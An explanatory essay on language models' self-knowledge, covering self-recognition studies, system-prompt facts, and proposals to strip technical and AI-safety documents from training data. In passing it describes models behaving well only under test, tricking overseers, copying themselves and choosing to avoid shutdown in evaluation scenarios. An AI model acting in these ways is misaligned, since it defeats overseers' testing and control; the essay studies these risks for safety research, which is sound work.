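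The models did no better at picking the writer from the list of ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer texts, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a phrase like "not merely X but Y", but the writer was Gemini, which uses "not merely" more often than any of the others. So nine of the ten models could reliably name their family without being able to recognise its writing.

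Reluctance may explain some of these failures. GPT-5's reasoning once leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. Bai and colleagues also mention that companies may train their models not to recognise themselves, so that they don't appear self-aware.

Models can be identified from their behaviour. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that uses one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". Some models keep giving an unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". The method compares these answers with earlier samples from known models. It matched 92 of 96 services to the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four turned out to be running a different model from the one it advertised.

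A similar set of questions could test whether a model recognises itself. Researchers would give it a false name and show it several unlabelled sets of one-word answers, one of which it had written in an earlier conversation. A model that relied on the false name would choose at random or pick the set that seemed to fit that name. A model could find its own set by working out how it would answer each question and picking the closest match. Other models shown the same sets would lack that information, so if the model identified its own set clearly more often than they did, that would be evidence of privileged access.

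### What developers tell their models

Companies do not rely on models recognising themselves. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that also gives the prompt in English, shows what the company tells one of its models in the Claude app. This is the version of 9 November 2026:

| Fact | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Name | Claude Opus 5 |
| Related models | Names and API identifiers, including those of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
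| Limit of reliable knowledge | End of May 2026 |
| Message limits and prices | An instruction to say that it does not know, and a link to the support site |
| Context window | Nothing |
| Tokenizer | Nothing |
| Parameter count, layers and numerical precision | Nothing |

Anthropic briefly suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, after the cutoff of Opus 5's training data. The prompt includes a notice about the suspension and states that the notice is Opus 5's only source for it. It also instructs the model to check for newer information when it can search the web. Ten days earlier, the prompt's list of current models had Fable 5.1 in place of Fable 5.2. Anthropic changed what Opus 5 could report about related models by editing the prompt, without retraining it.

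The prompt also covers two situations in which the conversation could mislead the model. Users can switch models partway through, so an earlier message that names a different model may have been correct when it was written. Anthropic's safeguards also sometimes redirect a question from Fable to Opus 5. Without this information, Opus 5 could wrongly deny that the user had chosen Fable. ChatGPT's voice mode made the opposite mistake when it named a stronger model than the one running.

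These prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, not to its API, as its *system prompts* page explains. Developers who build on the API have to supply the model's name themselves. Anthropic suggests a line for this that ends with "The current model is Claude Opus 5.5", while an earlier version of its guide has Claude Opus 4.8 in the same place. A developer who moves to the newer model but forgets to update the line will probably have a product that gives the wrong version.

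Other prompts may contain more technical facts. Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code, or its office assistant, Claude Cowork. Anthropic's API can also give some models a running count of their remaining tokens. The published prompt for the Claude app does not include the size of Opus 5's context window, so if a user asks for it there, the model's answer will come from its training or a web search.

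## Removing technical documentation from training data

Keeping a fact out of a model's training data is much harder than leaving it out of a system prompt, because the developer has to find and remove every document that contains it. Some safety researchers have proposed doing this so that a model knows little about what it is or how people test it.

### The case for withholding

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the model's internal states to check that they represented nothing else. The main aim was to keep the model from learning about people. Without detailed information about human behaviour, it would be much worse at tricking its overseers, but it could still work on problems such as protein folding.

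The same reasoning applies to knowledge about language models. A system that predicts how proteins fold does not need to know that it is a transformer with 36 layers. A later proposal would also remove machine-learning papers and discussions of AI safety from the training data of general models. To behave well only while being tested, a model would have to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, what its overseers look for and how a test differs from real use. All of this is explained on the web, and a model would struggle to work it out without those explanations.

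*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) calls this kind of knowledge situational awareness. It distinguishes knowing how developers evaluate language models in general from using that knowledge to behave differently during an evaluation. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model with situational awareness could score well on safety tests and then take harmful actions after release.

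Withholding technical documentation is most attractive for narrow systems, which lose almost nothing without it. The choice is also partly reversible, since a developer could train a model without the documents, test it, and add them in later training if that seems safe. Removing chatbot transcripts might even make a model more accurate about itself, because models probably learn to call themselves by the wrong name from such transcripts.

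But the technical specification is probably the least dangerous thing a model can learn about itself. A model can recognize that a conversation looks like a test without knowing how many layers it has. A model trying to copy itself might use its parameter count and precision to calculate the size of its files, but if it had access to the files, it could look up their size. The safety argument for removing documents about testing and oversight is stronger than the one for removing model cards and tokenizer code.

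### What a filtered model would lose

Coding assistants need this knowledge because programmers use them to write software that calls other language models, and that software has to count tokens and stay within context windows. A model that had never read any tokenizer code would write such software badly, so the makers of general assistants are unlikely to accept the loss. Removing machine-learning papers might also weaken a model's reasoning in general. Supporters of the proposal doubt that removing AI safety forums alone would have this effect, because the forums are a tiny share of the training text, but they don't rule it out for removing the papers.

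Users would notice the removal too, because a model trained without any text about context windows couldn't usefully answer whether a long contract will fit. It also couldn't plan around its own limit. If asked for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, it would have no reason to expect that the service might cut it off. It might also be less likely to stop early on puzzles that do fit, which is an argument for removing the documentation. A developer could put the limit in the prompt, but a model that had never learned what a token is could make little use of a notice such as "165000 remaining".

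Another objection is that filtering could hinder safety research. Several plans for making advanced AI safe rely on models to help with the research, and a model that knows nothing about the field would be a poor assistant. STEM AI had the same weakness, since a model confined to science problems could speed up technology without helping anyone control it. Supporters of filtering reply that developers could train a separate research assistant on the removed documents once they trust the underlying model.

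### Choosing the documents

The first step is to decide which documents count. The main candidates differ in what they teach and in what else a model would lose with them:

| Documents | What they teach about language models | What else would go |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | How networks and training work | Mathematics and statistics |
| Model cards | Sizes, context windows and test results of earlier models | Very little |
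| Tokenizer code | Vocabularies and merge rules | Examples of text-processing code |
| Forum posts | Rules of thumb, known failures, test methods | General technical discussion |
| Chatbot transcripts | Names, makers and typical disclaimers | Examples of helpful answers |

Developers usually publish a model's card after its pretraining data ends, so removing model cards from that data mostly removes facts about the model's predecessors. The model could otherwise use those facts to guess about itself.

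The second step is to classify the documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for dangerous biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. More than 91% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then classify the rest by their meaning. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

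A list of key terms would work less well for finding documents about language models, because many of the technical terms are ordinary words. A page about electrical engineering may well contain "transformer", "layer" and "parameter", and a page about an amusement arcade may mention tokens. The classifier would therefore have more irrelevant pages to filter out.

After removing the documents, the developer has to train the model again from the beginning, so mistakes are expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each model, even though the models had only 6.9 billion parameters.

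The last step is to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered copy. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option biology test, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A test on specifications would need the same check. If the options for a context window are 131,072, 90,001, 17 and 3, a model may pick the first just because it is a power of two.

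### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1 billion documents, and 1 million of them (0.1%) contain technical information about language models. A filter that catches 99% of these leaves 10,000 in the training set.

The filter will also flag some unrelated documents. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999 million, the developer loses about ten unrelated documents for every relevant one. A second classifier can rescue most of them, but it will also let some relevant documents back in. Suppose it correctly clears 95% of the unrelated documents that the filter flagged and wrongly clears 2% of the relevant ones:

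| | First filter only | With second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents removed | 990,000 | 970,200 |
| Relevant documents left | 10,000 | 29,800 |
| Unrelated documents removed | 9,990,000 | 499,500 |

The second classifier saves about 9.5 million unrelated documents but nearly triples the number of relevant ones left.

Whether a particular fact survives depends on how many documents contain it. If a fact appears in *k* documents and the first filter misses each one with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one copy remains is

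1 − 0.99^*k*

If a filter misses 1% of relevant documents, a fact that appears in 20 of them has about an 18% chance of surviving in at least one. A fact in 5,000 documents would leave about 50 copies. Such a filter would remove most obscure details but leave traces of anything famous, such as the claim that a token is about three quarters of a word. The 18% figure assumes that misses are independent, but real filters tend to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly, such as posts in a language that the classifier handles badly.

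### Other ways to withhold a fact

A developer can also edit documents instead of deleting them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. The model can still learn grammar and reasoning from such text, but it can't connect facts with names. A program replaces the names in each user's question in the same way and restores them in the answer. If a developer also replaced the names of language models, a model could still learn from a model card that some model has 36 layers, but not which one. General explanations of tokens and context windows would remain.

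A stronger method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gives the unwanted text a lower probability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated gradient ascent on medical text with ordinary training on a filtered data set. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to learn the subject afterwards as a model trained only on filtered data. This approach would be risky for tokenizer code, which shares a lot with the ordinary code that a developer wants the model to learn.

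Supporters of withholding technical documentation have also suggested adding false documents to mislead a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with false biology documents and found no convincing benefit over filtering. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better. False specifications would also mislead users, because the model might tell them the wrong context window size.

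### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strongest filter removed every document flagged by the list of key terms, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they did not do noticeably worse on other subjects.

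The filtering was also hard to undo. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training on dangerous text. The filtered models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on unrelated text, which quickly broke one of the other safeguards, did not bring the knowledge back either.

However, the filtered models could use biological facts in their prompts, and they did well when the researchers included a summary of the relevant paper with each question. A developer could similarly leave a specification out of the training data and still supply it to selected users through the prompt.

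The result may not carry over to knowledge about language models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A parameter count is a precise fact, but suspecting that a conversation is a test is closer to a tendency, and stories, news reports and job advertisements could all contribute to it.

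Models would also relearn technical documentation much more easily than dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to collect suitable text on dangerous biology, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the data and tests they used. Anyone can download thousands of papers and model cards about language models for free. The size of a context window is also a single number, so a model would need far less text to relearn it than to regain a useful knowledge of virology.

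Tice and colleagues came closest to testing the proposal. They used a list of key terms to remove general discussion of AI, along with texts that portray intelligent machines negatively, such as stories about the fictional computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but the filtered model kept a basic knowledge of AI. They also trained a model on unfiltered data plus about 1% extra, artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well. They told the models they were AI assistants and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a safe action and an unsafe one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of unsafe choices before any conversational training.

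| Training data | Questions based on articles (%) | Questions based on textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The added documents described situations similar to those in the article questions, which could have inflated their effect there. But the effect was just as strong on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. For a developer who mainly wants a model to choose safe actions, these results are a reason to add documents instead of removing them. The test does not measure how much the models knew about themselves, or whether the safer models would have been worse at recognising a test.

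### Self-descriptions added after pretraining

Even a perfect pretraining filter would not affect the later stages of training, which supply most of what a model says about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training data of two open model families for phrases that chatbots use to describe themselves. Two of the datasets, the Pile and Dolma, are used for pretraining. The other two are used to train a model to hold conversations, first on example dialogues and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the number of occurrences per billion tokens.

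| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I am a language model" | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |

The difference is mainly in how concentrated the phrases are. OLMo 2, the newer of the two model families, was pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens and then trained on 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues. At the rates in the table, the first phrase would occur roughly 1,100 times in the pretraining text and 1,700 times in the dialogues. Yet the version with 1 billion parameters referred to itself as an AI in only 1.8% of its texts after pretraining, and in 31.1% after training on the dialogues. In the dialogues, the phrase made up a much larger share of the text and appeared in the assistant's own replies.

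A developer who wanted a model not to describe itself as a language model would therefore have to filter the dialogues too. This is easier than filtering the web, because the dialogues are a small, curated set. The resulting model might describe itself as a person. Even after its conversational training, OLMo 2 wrote about a typical human day when Šekrst asked it for a diary entry. The models Šekrst tested were small, and companies train commercial assistants much more heavily on their identity.

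### Piecing facts together

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but a model may be able to infer the fact from the documents that remain. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning" for using facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt. They proposed watching for this ability because situational awareness depends on it, and were surprised to find that language models could reason this way.

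*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability on facts that no single training document contained. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Others, trained on pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*), could write a definition of *f*.

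Specifications are well suited to this kind of inference because they are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a filter removes every statement of gpt-oss-120b's parameter count, including its name. It misses a download page that gives the model's size as 60.8 GiB and a forum comment that mentions 4.25 bits per parameter. The download is about 522 billion bits, so the number of parameters is roughly

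522 billion / 4.25 ≈ 123 billion

The true figure is 116.8 billion. The estimate is slightly too high because some parameters take up more than 4.25 bits. A later model that had learned both facts could do this calculation, but it would know the size of gpt-oss-120b, not its own.

*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, objects more broadly that an AI clever enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve a goal after being switched off. This is convincing for general principles, which follow from having almost any goal, but much less so for arbitrary numbers. An AI can't deduce a context window of 131,072 tokens without some evidence about the particular model.

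No one seems to have published an experiment that removes documentation on language models from the training data and then tests whether a model can reconstruct it. Researchers could run a small-scale version with an invented model. They would train one copy of a real model on documents that give the invented model's file size, another on documents that give its bits per parameter, and a third on both sets, then ask each copy for the invented model's parameter count. If only the third copy answered correctly, it would have combined the two facts.

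### Models that have never read about computers

Models trained only on old books and newspapers offer a natural test, because their training text predates language models. Ranke-4B is a family of such 4-billion-parameter models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, Ranke-4B's developers trained it on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. The researchers also built its tokenizer from this text to keep modern words out of the vocabulary. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

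Filtering by date still lets modern text through, though it should be easier than filtering by topic. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events from before and after its cutoff. One version showed some knowledge of 0.6% of the later events but only 20.3% of the earlier ones, so its training data may cover more of the later events than it could recall. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that appeared in many volumes over the years. The library records gave the date of the first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. Talkie's developers also used a classifier to detect out-of-place modern text, but the model still shows knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

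Modern ideas can also enter a model through conversational training. Levine and colleagues began talkie's conversational training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then used a Claude model to score its answers and trained it further on conversations with another Claude model. After this process, an earlier version answered in the style of a modern web list. If talkie called itself an assistant, it might have learned that from Claude.

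Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Each of its example answers contains only words from the historical passage it is based on, plus a short list of common function words. A modern model wrote some of the questions, but the answers could hardly have taught TypewriterLM to call itself a language model. TypewriterLM is therefore the better subject for a test of self-knowledge.

No one seems to have measured what these models say about themselves. The published evaluations of TypewriterLM and talkie cover historical events, language understanding and other general skills. TypewriterLM would probably answer "What are you?" as if it were a person from the period its training text comes from, since people wrote nearly all of that text. More informative tests would need no technical words. Researchers could check whether the model spells its tokens correctly, produces canonical tokens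 and encodes the length of its answer before writing it. They could then explain in the prompt what a token is and see whether the model can describe how it received a word.

A weak result from TypewriterLM could be due to limited ability, because it scores below GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on easy science questions. Levine and colleagues have a control for this problem, a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design but trained on web text. If the twin could report its token boundaries and talkie could not, even though both spelled equally well, the difference would probably come from the text about tokenizers in their training data.

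### Facts that filtering can and cannot remove

Removing technical documentation affects a model's knowledge of some facts much more than others, depending on whether the model can also learn them from ordinary text. The table applies when the filter is thorough and the system prompt contains no technical information.

| Fact | Expected effect of filtering | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in its tokens | Small | Ordinary text teaches spelling |
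| Which tokens normally follow each other | None | All training text passes through the tokenizer |
| How much text it has read | Small | The network can infer this while it runs |
| What a token is, and how many a text contains | Large | Few documents outside computing explain it |
| Context window | Large | Predicting text does not require the number |
| Parameter count and number of layers | Large | Even a rough estimate from how much it knows requires published figures for other models |
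| Numerical precision | Large | Hidden states contain traces of it, but the model has to learn what to call them |
| Name | Depends on later training | Developers usually teach it through example dialogues |

A model would still learn the first three facts after filtering, because it needs them to predict text or acquires them in the process. But filtering could leave it without the words to describe them.

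The other technical facts in the table would stay hidden only as long as the model had no other source for them. A model with a search tool could look up most of them, so its developer would also have to filter the search results.
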